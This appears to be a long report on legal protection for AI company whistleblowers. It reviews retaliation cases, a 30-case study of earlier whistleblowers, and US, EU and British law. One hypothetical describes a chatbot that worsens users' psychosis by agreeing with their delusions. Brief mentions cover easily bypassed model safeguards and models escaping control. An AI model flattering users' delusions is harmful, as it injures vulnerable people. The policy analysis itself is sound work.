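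Current employees of AI companies have more often spoken out in groups. The letter that Wang signed in the summer of 2026 was probably *Pacing the Frontier*, which dates from that July and has more than 1,100 signatures from AI company employees. Even if OpenAI's three dismissed researchers all signed it, they would be less than 0.3% of the signatories. The letter also probably wasn't why Wang was fired in October, because Altman had endorsed a similar idea in September. Joining a large letter appears to be one of the safest ways to speak out, because a company can hardly dismiss hundreds of its staff at once and a signature reveals nothing confidential. But it also conveys the least information, and investigators cannot use it to find out which safeguard failed.

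Current employees were more cautious in June 2024, when the OpenAI employees who signed the open letter on the right to warn withheld their names. Many more people signed the 2026 call to slow the whole industry down, which suggests that staff became more willing to speak out together. But signing that call accused their own employer of much less than complaining about its secrecy agreements did.

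Some insiders suffer no known punishment but are ignored. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. This account comes from the House members' letter, which cites The New York Times. Constantin reports the members' complaint that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter. The two employees apparently avoided retaliation by reporting internally.

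### Lawsuits by companies

The cases above include no lawsuit by a frontier AI company against a former employee over a safety disclosure, and the press coverage of the 2026 dismissals mentions none. This is weaker evidence of low legal risk than it sounds, because threatening letters are not normally public and OpenAI's employees have agreed to take disputes to private arbitration. The public critics have also mostly avoided revealing secrets.

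AI companies do sue when they think someone has taken secrets to a competitor. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot. He had sold about $7 million of xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. Within days a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI. The order was an early measure to prevent possible harm, so it did not establish that xAI's allegations were true.

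A suit like that is attractive to an AI company because the rival might gain from the files, the employee looks disloyal, and other engineers can support the company without feeling that it has attacked their principles. A suit against someone who exposed a danger would have none of these advantages. But Li's case also shows how fast a frontier company can get a court order when it believes its secrets are at risk. An insider who copies files for a safety report should expect the company to make similar accusations against her, at least at first.

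An older case at Tesla shows what can happen when an employee does reveal confidential information. Martin Tripp, a technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, gave internal information to Business Insider in 2018. He claimed that the factory was wasting large amounts of material and that damaged battery cells had gone into cars, which Tesla denied. Tesla sued him that June, accusing him of hacking its systems and giving data to outsiders, and later sought $167 million. In 2020 he agreed to pay $400,000 to settle, a sum that would still ruin many technicians. Elon Musk ran Tesla at the time and now also controls xAI, so the case is some evidence of how he might treat a leak there.

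Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, described earlier, concerned a 2017 severance agreement, not stolen files. In March 2025 an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting her book. The book still became a bestseller, and the next month she testified about Meta before a Senate subcommittee. That September Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach of the agreement and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that she had not had to pay anything under the agreement.

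At Theranos, two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, challenged the company's claims about its blood tests. Shultz complained to a state regulator under a false name and later spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Theranos's lawyers pressed him to name the paper's other sources and sign new confidentiality agreements, but he refused. Although the company never sued him, his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. Cheung also received a legal threat and then reported the laboratory to federal regulators. A jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of fraud in 2022.

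Shultz was right and won in the end, and no court heard a claim against him, but his defence still cost about as much as Tripp paid to settle. A count of lawsuits would leave out that cost. The frontier AI companies may have sent similar threats that the recipients have kept private, perhaps because a settlement required it.

### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

Only a few insiders at AI companies have spoken out in a way that could test how companies respond, so whistleblower cases from other industries are useful evidence. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, chose 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project and one from Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, the researchers spent about 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews,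 news reports and academic work, and recorded answers to 58 questions.

The researchers often could not find an answer, so they reported their results as ranges. The lower figure is the percentage if none of the unclear cases had the outcome, and the upper figure is the percentage if all of them did. The table gives these percentages as numbers of people.

| Outcome | Share of cases | People out of 30 |
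|---|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% | 17–20 |
| Harassment | 27–37% | 8–11 |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% | 6–9 |
| Death threats | 13–23% | 4–7 |
| Harm to career | 43–57% | 13–17 |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% | 7–12 |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% | 5–9 |
| Sought anonymity | 13% | 4 |

Most of these people suffered for speaking out, but their outcomes varied. At most three in ten lost their jobs unjustly. Between a sixth and a third ended up with better careers, like Erin Brockovich, who investigated pollution by a Californian energy company and later became a campaigner. But Brockovich was an outsider, and at least 90% of the sample were insiders who depended on the organisation they accused.

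The whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent recipients over time. Half made their first report to someone inside, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside, so at least a third started inside and later went outside. An AI employee who plans to raise a concern with her manager may end up going to a regulator or a reporter, at much greater legal risk than she expected at first.

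Only four people sought anonymity. All four got it, but two later lost it. Those two were Chelsea Manning, who gave American military files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who gave a secret report to the news site The Intercept. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often whistleblowers lose their anonymity, and both women had leaked classified government documents, which the authorities investigate with powers that no AI company has.

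### How representative are the known cases?

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and consists of famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. Even if the 30 whistleblowers had been chosen at random, finding that 17 suffered retaliation would give a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 73% for the true rate. The sample was not random, because the researchers could choose only from whistleblowers who were already on a list.

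The retaliation rate is probably too high because the sample favours famous cases. Newspapers are more likely to report a dismissal than a case in which a manager thanks an engineer and fixes the problem. The researchers suspect that fame also biases their figure for anonymity, since anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. The retaliation rate could instead be too low if the sample favours whistleblowers who succeeded. An organisation may find it harder to keep punishing someone after the public learns that she was right, and people whose warnings failed may have suffered more without anyone recording it.

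The sample also differs from AI staff in important ways. About 43% of the cases came from government, and intelligence was the most common field, at 20%. Intelligence officers can be prosecuted for disclosures that would lead only to a civil suit at a private company. On the other hand, AI researchers work in a small, closely connected industry, which could make the social consequences of speaking out worse, according to the paper. Employers can also use researchers' equity to put pressure on them, which few of the 30 would have faced.

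The AI cases have a similar problem. Suppose that 200 insiders raise safety concerns in one year. Their companies fire 20 of them and quietly penalise another 40, for instance by passing them over for promotion. The other 140 face no retaliation. Journalists write about 10 of the people who were fired and 9 of those who were left alone.

A reader of the news would then know of 19 people who raised concerns, 10 of whom (53%) had lost their jobs. The reader would greatly overestimate the danger, because the real chance of dismissal was 10% and the chance of any punishment was 30%. But someone who used the same articles to count the people punished would find 10 when there were actually 60, and would underestimate how much retaliation was going on.

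The risk of being sued by an AI company is hard to estimate for a different reason, which is that there seem to be no cases to count. If 30 former employees had criticised their companies and none had been sued, the risk could still be fairly high. Even if each person had a 10% risk, there would be about a 4% chance of no suits. The lack of known suits therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, at least for the kind of criticism people have made so far. But we can't tell from it whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in twenty, a difference that would matter a great deal to an insider with several million dollars at stake.

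Karl Koch wants companies to publish figures on internal reports. These would supply much of the missing information, especially if companies tracked each employee who made a report for a couple of years. Someone independent would need to check the figures, because a company might classify a disputed dismissal as misconduct. Without such figures, an honest executive may believe that her company never retaliates because she hasn't heard that a manager stopped inviting an engineer to meetings after the engineer made a report.

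The insiders who spoke out are also not typical of everyone who could have. Coxon had no vested Anthropic equity to lose. The twelve OpenAI staff who backed Musk's case against the company had already left it, and Kim had a new job. Many of those who expected to suffer most presumably stayed silent, so nobody knows what would have happened to them. An employee could face a much higher risk than the people whose names are public if her visa depends on her job and she could prove her claim only by revealing a secret test result.

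## What United States law protects today

No American law now in force protects everyone at an AI company who reports a serious danger. Federal law mostly protects people who report fraud. California protects people who report lawbreaking, and some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers that break no law. New York's law covers more kinds of danger, but most leading American AI developers are headquartered in California.

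### Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. It protects employees of companies whose securities are registered with the SEC or that must file regular reports with it, mostly companies listed on a stock market. It also covers subsidiaries whose results appear in a listed parent's accounts.

The employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule or another federal law against defrauding shareholders. She can report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If she wins a retaliation case, she can get her job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and special damages that include her legal fees, but not punitive damages.

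The Act also stops employers from forcing these claims into private arbitration. But an employee has only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and she can go to a federal court only if the department has not made a final decision within another 180 days. Devin Kim, the engineer who sued xAI almost nine months after his dismissal, would have missed the first deadline. (xAI was a private company when it dismissed him, so he probably couldn't have used the Act anyway.)

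The burden of proof favours the employee. She has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, but not that it was the only reason. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her without the report.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee doesn't have to prove that the company meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS fired him in 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. In February 2025, 13 years after Murray lost his job, the appeals court ordered a new trial because of a different problem with the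 jury instructions.

The ruling matters for AI staff because a manager can fire a critic without malice. He may sincerely think that an engineer who keeps questioning a release date is bad for the team. If her protected reports contributed to that opinion and the opinion led to her dismissal, she can still win her case.

### Dodd-Frank and the SEC's rule on agreements

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers possible violations of securities law at private companies as well as public ones, so OpenAI's staff can use it. But it protects employees from retaliation only if they have already reported to the SEC. Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that he was therefore not a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank. He had also missed the 180-day deadline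 for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

An employee who qualifies under Dodd-Frank can get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal fees. For example, an engineer with a $300,000 salary who earned nothing for 18 months after her dismissal would have lost $450,000. Before interest, she could recover $450,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley or $900,000 under Dodd-Frank. A qualifying employee can sue under Dodd-Frank directly in federal court, normally within six years, although some appeals courts have let employers send these claims to arbitration.

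The SEC also pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. If it collected $20 million, the award would be $2 million to $6 million. Contractors and former employees can qualify too.

These rules make it risky for staff at private companies to raise a concern internally first. If an OpenAI engineer tells only her manager that the company has misled investors, and OpenAI fires her the next day, she has no Dodd-Frank claim. Sending the SEC an anonymous report first might not protect her either, because she would probably have to show that OpenAI fired her for that report, and therefore that it knew or suspected she had made it. At a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her for telling her manager.

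SEC Rule 21F-17 bans obstructing reports to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce an NDA. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million for breaking the rule. It had asked customers who received certain payments or credits to sign releases that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own initiative.

The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements made a similar allegation. But only the SEC can enforce the rule, and Debevoise reported that it has brought fewer of these cases recently. The rule gives an employee a good defence if her company tries to enforce an NDA against her for contacting the SEC, but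 it doesn't let her sue for compensation.

### How a safety warning becomes a fraud complaint

Neither federal act mentions dangerous technology. Because the SEC regulates securities, an evaluator who tells it that a model's safeguards failed a test needs to identify something the company told investors, explain why the test result makes that statement false or misleading, and explain why a reasonable investor would care. For example, she might write that the company told investors in March that its safeguards worked, that a February test had shown they failed, and that a disaster could destroy the company's business. She needs to reasonably believe this, but she does not need to prove it.

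This protection depends more on what the company has said than on how dangerous the model is. If the company has warned investors that terrorists might misuse its models but made no promises about its safeguards, an evaluator could discover a much worse danger and have no fraud to report.

A stock market listing makes a securities complaint easier. The company has to publish a prospectus and then regular reports, so there are more statements that a test result might contradict. Its American staff also gain protection under Sarbanes-Oxley when they take a concern about fraud to a manager. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. xAI's staff probably gained it in June, when its new owner, SpaceX, listed. Google and Meta have been public companies for years.

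OpenAI's staff are still in a weaker position. Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower section covers companies that have registered securities or must file reports. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, but a confidential draft neither registers securities nor creates a duty to file reports. Listing also does not protect people whose company dismissed them before it listed.

Two lesser-known federal statutes might protect some safety warnings even when no fraud is involved. They cover employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to Congress, an inspector general, certain other officials or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. An employee who wins can get her job back, along with lost pay and other compensation. The San Francisco Public Press noted that the Department of Defense announced partnerships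 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It is uncertain how much this helps their staff, because a court might require the danger to be connected to the government work, and some defence technology deals use a type of agreement that may not count as a contract. Still, a lawyer advising an employee of an AI company should probably check whether the company has federal contracts.

### California's general whistleblower law

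*Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* covers employees in every industry, at both private and public companies. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The violation need not involve fraud. She can give the information to a government agency, a person with authority over her, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry.

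The burden of proof works much as it does under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that courts must use this test. Suppose an engineer reports a false safety statement to her manager, and the company dismisses her six weeks later for using an unapproved messaging app. If she shows that the report contributed to the decision, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her for using the app even without the report. The company will struggle to prove this if a dozen colleagues used the same app and kept their jobs.

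The whistleblower can recover lost pay, other damages and legal fees, and can ask a court to order that she get her job back. The state can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, calls this penalty meagre in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* and thinks a lawsuit by the whistleblower would deter a large AI developer more. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue.

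California employees can also sue under the public policy exception, which can lead to punitive damages. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this exception already gives AI employees significant rights. But California courts expect the employee to tie the policy to an existing constitutional provision, statute or regulation.

### What SB 53 added

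SB 53 gave AI employees more violations to report. A large developer must now follow its own published framework, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state, and publish summaries of its risk tests before or when it releases a model. Under section 1102.5, an employee in any job can report a suspected breach. The Institute for Law & AI points out that staff therefore have legal protection when they correct a company's false statements about its safety framework, as long as they go to the authorities and not to the public.

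SB 53 also protects a smaller group of employees who report danger, even if the company has broken no law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

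A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and passes the threshold that Ronickher and Rothberg object to: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
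- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some very large dangers. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out falls outside the second category, however many people it could hurt. The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and information already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion.

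Even training material for lawyers can make the protection look broader than it is. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), from CEB, which trains California lawyers, gives the example of an engineer who notices that an AI system controlling a regional power grid could overload transformers and cause more than $1 billion in damage. It says that SB 53 protects her if she reports this internally. But SB 53 would cover her only if she worked for the frontier developer, and power companies normally run grids. Her job would also have to include responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, and a plain malfunction might not fit any of the three categories.

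SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The San Francisco Public Press mistakenly listed the law as offering no protection before harm occurs. It focused on the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly does require death, injury or damage. That definition determines which employees the provision covers rather than what they can report. Luskin correctly objects that whistleblowers would have to show more than a sincere concern, but reasonable cause to believe in a danger is still much easier to show than the danger itself.

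It is less clear who counts as a covered employee. Critical safety incidents include thefts of model weights that cause a loss of property, so the Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. A product engineer who finds a dangerous flaw by accident may not know whether she is covered until a court decides.

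Early drafts of the bill covered every employee, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators narrowed the protection between 2 and 5 September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the paper that covering too many people would let more of them abuse the protection and endanger trade secrets. That concern is reasonable for public disclosures, but it is a weaker reason to exclude a product engineer who reports in confidence to the Attorney General, because she can already give that office the same secrets if she suspects a violation of law.

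A covered employee gets the same favourable burden of proof as under section 1102.5, and if she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. She can also ask for a temporary order while the case is pending. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees, and it must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The order stays in force during an appeal. A fired safety researcher might get her job back while she is still suing, which could matter more to her than damages several years later.

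SB 53 does not explicitly provide for back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and Luskin expects companies to dispute which of these a court can award. An employee can probably make up for much of this omission by bringing other claims under California law, because SB 53 expressly adds its remedies to those under other state laws. Luskin notes that SB 53 also leaves arbitration agreements in place. The statute does not mention the loss of equity, but cancelling an employee's shares because she reported to the Attorney General would probably count as retaliation.

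SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights. It also bans contracts that obstruct protected disclosures, but an NDA can still forbid disclosures to recipients the law doesn't cover.

The federal government may challenge California's AI rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules by Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer, still described California's SB 53 as effective in November 2026. Section 1102.5 would probably survive even a successful challenge to SB 53, because it applies to all industries. But staff would lose SB 53's protection for reporting AI-specific violations.

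### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects people who report something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Since January 2022 it has covered employees, former employees and independent contractors who disclose such conduct, or threaten to disclose it, to a supervisor or public body, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022). A serious danger to one member of the public might be enough under section 740, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, while a risk that could injure 50 people is too small to qualify under SB 53.

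The employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. She can skip this step in some situations, for instance if she reasonably fears that her supervisor will destroy evidence or if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health.

A whistleblower has two years to sue under section 740 of New York's Labor Law and can ask for a jury. She can seek reinstatement, lost wages and legal fees. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the 2022 amendments added front pay (compensation for future earnings), a $10,000 civil penalty and punitive damages. The amended law counts threats to report a worker to immigration authorities as retaliation, along with actions that would damage a former employee's future career. These protections would help a researcher who is on a visa or who fears that her old managers will warn other AI companies about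 her. Unlike California law, section 740 does not require the company to justify the dismissal by clear and convincing evidence.

A researcher who works in a company's New York office can probably use section 740, even if the company's headquarters are in California, but a researcher who works for the same company in San Francisco probably cannot.

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not add its own whistleblower protection. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the state will rely on its existing law instead. But the Act will create new legal duties, so staff will be able to use section 740 to report a suspected breach of those duties without showing that the breach is dangerous.

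Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, includes whistleblower protections. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 reports that it protects covered employees and amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for reporting violations in good faith. SB 315 does not create a private right to sue, so a worker would probably have to sue under the Whistleblower Act, which already covers employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

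Connecticut's protections came into force on 1 October 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). They apply to frontier developers that do business in the state. They cover people who already count as whistleblowers under Connecticut law, as well as employees responsible for addressing catastrophic risks who reasonably believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* notes that Connecticut, unlike California, does not require developers to publish safety information. Employees outside the risk team therefore have fewer new violations to report than they would in California.

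### Two disclosures under these laws

Suppose a large developer publishes a report saying that its new model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, but leaves out an internal test from before the release, which showed that users could easily get around the model's safeguard. At another developer, internal data suggests that a popular chatbot makes some users' psychosis worse by agreeing with their delusions, and managers decide not to change it. An employee at each company confidentially reports the problem to a suitable government agency.

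| Law | Hidden failure of the biological weapons safeguard | Chatbot that worsens psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Protected at a listed company if she reasonably believes it misled investors | The same |
| Dodd-Frank | Protected at any company if she reports a possible securities violation to the SEC | The same |
| California § 1102.5 | Protected, because the company may have broken SB 53 | Protected only if she reasonably suspects some violation of law |
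| SB 53's rule on danger | Protected if her job involves the risk of critical safety incidents | Not protected |
| New York § 740 | Protected | Probably protected |

The biological weapons case is strong because the company has probably made a false statement about a catastrophic risk. Any of its California employees, including one in marketing, could report the statement. SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but the employee would need only reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

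Her position would be worse if the company had discovered the failure after publishing an honest report and had followed its own framework. There might then be no violation, so in California the marketing employee would probably lose her protection while the safety evaluator kept hers. The company might also argue that the model only repeats information from textbooks. The evaluator would need some reason to think the model gives expert-level help that people could not easily find elsewhere.

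The psychosis case does not meet SB 53's danger test even if the chatbot seriously harms 500 people. The harm does not involve a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control, and it happens to users separately rather than in a single incident. Yet the danger is plausible, and The Legal 500 uses chatbots that encourage delusions as an example of why AI staff need protection.

In California, the employee would need reason to suspect that the company had broken a law. If it advertised the chatbot as safe for vulnerable people, she could reasonably suspect that it had deceived consumers. California also requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, so she could report the company if it had none. But if the company made no false claims and the chatbot handled suicidal users properly, the company might not be breaking either law even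 if the chatbot fed users' delusions.

In New York she could report the danger itself. The company would probably dispute the evidence, perhaps by arguing that people who are already becoming psychotic use chatbots more. She would not have to settle that question, but she would need better grounds than a few worrying conversations. Her grounds would be much stronger if she had internal data showing that users got worse after long conversations and that a less agreeable version of the chatbot did them less harm.

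A securities complaint could work in either case if the facts mattered enough to investors. For example, if users' families were suing over the chatbot and the company told shareholders it knew of no evidence of harm, the employee could report that statement to the SEC.

### Former employees and contractors

An employee fired for making a protected report can sue. The law is less clear if she resigns before reporting the danger, because most of these statutes mainly protect jobs. New York law expressly covers former employees, and the Labor Department's rules on Sarbanes-Oxley also include them. California's section 1102.5 bars a new employer from punishing someone for a protected report at her old job, but it does not clearly bar the old employer from leaving her out of a tender offer. SB 53 is similarly unclear.

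New York protects contractors best. In California, section 1102.5 and SB 53 cover only employees, even though AI companies often use contractors to look for dangerous flaws. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. This could work because California presumes that paid workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise, although the rule has many exceptions.

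The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that Sarbanes-Oxley can protect employees of a private firm that works for a public company. A tester at a firm that Anthropic hires might therefore have a claim if her employer fired her for reporting that Anthropic had defrauded its shareholders. But if Anthropic responded to a critical test by hiring a different firm next time, these employment laws would not normally give the first firm a claim for the lost contract.

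### Disclosures to the press

None of these laws reliably protects either employee if she goes to a reporter. Boeing fired two auditors, Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides, for giving information to a Seattle newspaper. They argued that Sarbanes-Oxley should protect them because a news report might lead the authorities to investigate. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit disagreed because the statute lists who can receive a protected report, and journalists are not on the list. The California and New York laws also list who can receive one. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 has no express exception for public disclosure, even when a danger is imminent.

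An employee who reports to an agency and then speaks to a journalist is still protected for her report to the agency. But the company can say that it fired her for speaking to the journalist, which makes the firing much easier to defend than if she had spoken only to the agency.

Disclosures to outside safety groups have the same problem. METR is neither a government agency nor anyone's supervisor at OpenAI. If OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak because of what he told METR, these laws would probably not protect that conversation, although they might protect any warnings he had given his managers.

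## What European Union and British law protects

European Union and British law protect some disclosures that American law does not. In the European Union, an insider can sometimes go to the press without losing her protection. In Britain, she can report a danger even if her company has broken no law. These rules matter because Google DeepMind is based in London, and Californian developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in both London and Dublin.

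### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state had to write into its own law by December 2021. An employee relies mainly on her country's version, which may protect her more than the Directive requires. Every member state had passed such a law by July 2025, according to a guide for AI staff by Koivula and Koch. But the European Commission, the EU's executive body, reported in 2024 that several of these laws needed improvement, including in their protection against retaliation.

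The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach of EU law through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, shareholders, former staff and job applicants. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation for the report, and the firm the whistleblower works for. If an outside tester reported an AI developer and the developer retaliated by cancelling its contract with her firm, the firm would have a claim that it would not normally have under American employment law.

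The Directive's long list of forbidden retaliation includes blacklisting across an industry, harm to someone's reputation and financial loss. It doesn't mention tender offers, but if a company excluded a former employee from one because of her report, she could argue that she had suffered a financial loss. The Directive covers her both as a former worker and as a shareholder.

To be protected, a whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that it concerned a breach the Directive covers. She can be wrong, and her motives don't matter, though the Directive requires countries to penalise people who knowingly report false information. Breaches include those that are very likely to happen, and conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. They must relate to EU law in certain areas, such as product safety, public health, consumer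 protection and privacy. The Directive doesn't cover a danger that no EU rule addresses, however serious.

A whistleblower can report first to either her company or a public authority. The Directive encourages internal reporting only where the company can deal with the problem effectively and she sees no risk of retaliation. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Authorities must also respond within three months, or six in justified cases.

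She can go public, including through a journalist, in any of these situations:

- She has reported to an authority, with or without telling her company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time.
- She reasonably believes there may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because the company might destroy the evidence.

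Under the Directive's wording, an employee whose internal report goes unanswered must also report to an authority before going public, unless one of the other situations applies. Koivula and Koch suggest that the unanswered internal report is enough. The rule on irreversible damage could help an employee whose company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The rule would be much harder to use for a model that is still in training and might become dangerous next year.

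If a company punishes a whistleblower, she only has to show that she made a qualifying report and suffered harm. The law then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the company must prove that it had justified grounds. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the decision to punish her. If OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had worked in Dublin and made qualifying reports before their dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove the misconduct it has publicly described only in general terms.

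The Directive also protects her from lawsuits over the disclosure, as long as she reasonably believed that it was necessary to reveal the breach. This immunity is much broader than the American one for trade secrets, because it also covers claims for breach of contract, defamation and copyright infringement, and it applies to public disclosures that meet the conditions above. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime to get it. It would normally be safe to copy a report that she had permission to open, but not to break into a colleague's account. She would risk losing the immunity if she handed over a whole project folder when one report was enough to reveal the breach.

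No contract can take these rights away, and the Directive specifically rules out doing so through an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute. But the Directive leaves in place the rules that protect classified information and lawyers' confidential advice.

### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had come into force six days earlier. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the package postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but did not change Article 87 or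 its starting date.

The postponement matters little to frontier AI staff because the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. They must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. The Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based.

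Bullock and Arnold's evaluator, whose company released a model with safeguards that its staff thought were easy to bypass, would therefore be in a stronger position in Dublin than in San Francisco. She could argue that the weak safeguards were a failure to reduce a systemic risk, without having to find a false public statement or show that her job made her responsible for catastrophic risk. The company might reply that it had done enough to meet the Act's general wording, but she would need only reasonable grounds to believe otherwise.

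Reports about unreleased models are less clearly protected. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Koivula and Koch thought it unclear whether the Directive would protect a report about risks from a model that a company uses only internally. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, so an employee who reports a problem with one of those models today may be describing a failure to meet a duty that does not yet bind the company.

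Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be slow to apply the change in their national law. If a country's whistleblower statute lists the EU laws it covers and omits the AI Act, a company might argue that the statute doesn't protect an employee who reports a breach of the Act. The employee could reply that Article 87 is binding EU law.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models and accepts anonymous reports online through the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority.

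Before 2 August 2026, the Commission held that protection from retaliation did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Commission also warned that employees who broke an NDA to make such a report had no legal protection if their employer retaliated, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Koch's organisation, AIWI, disagreed. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive already covered reports about product safety.

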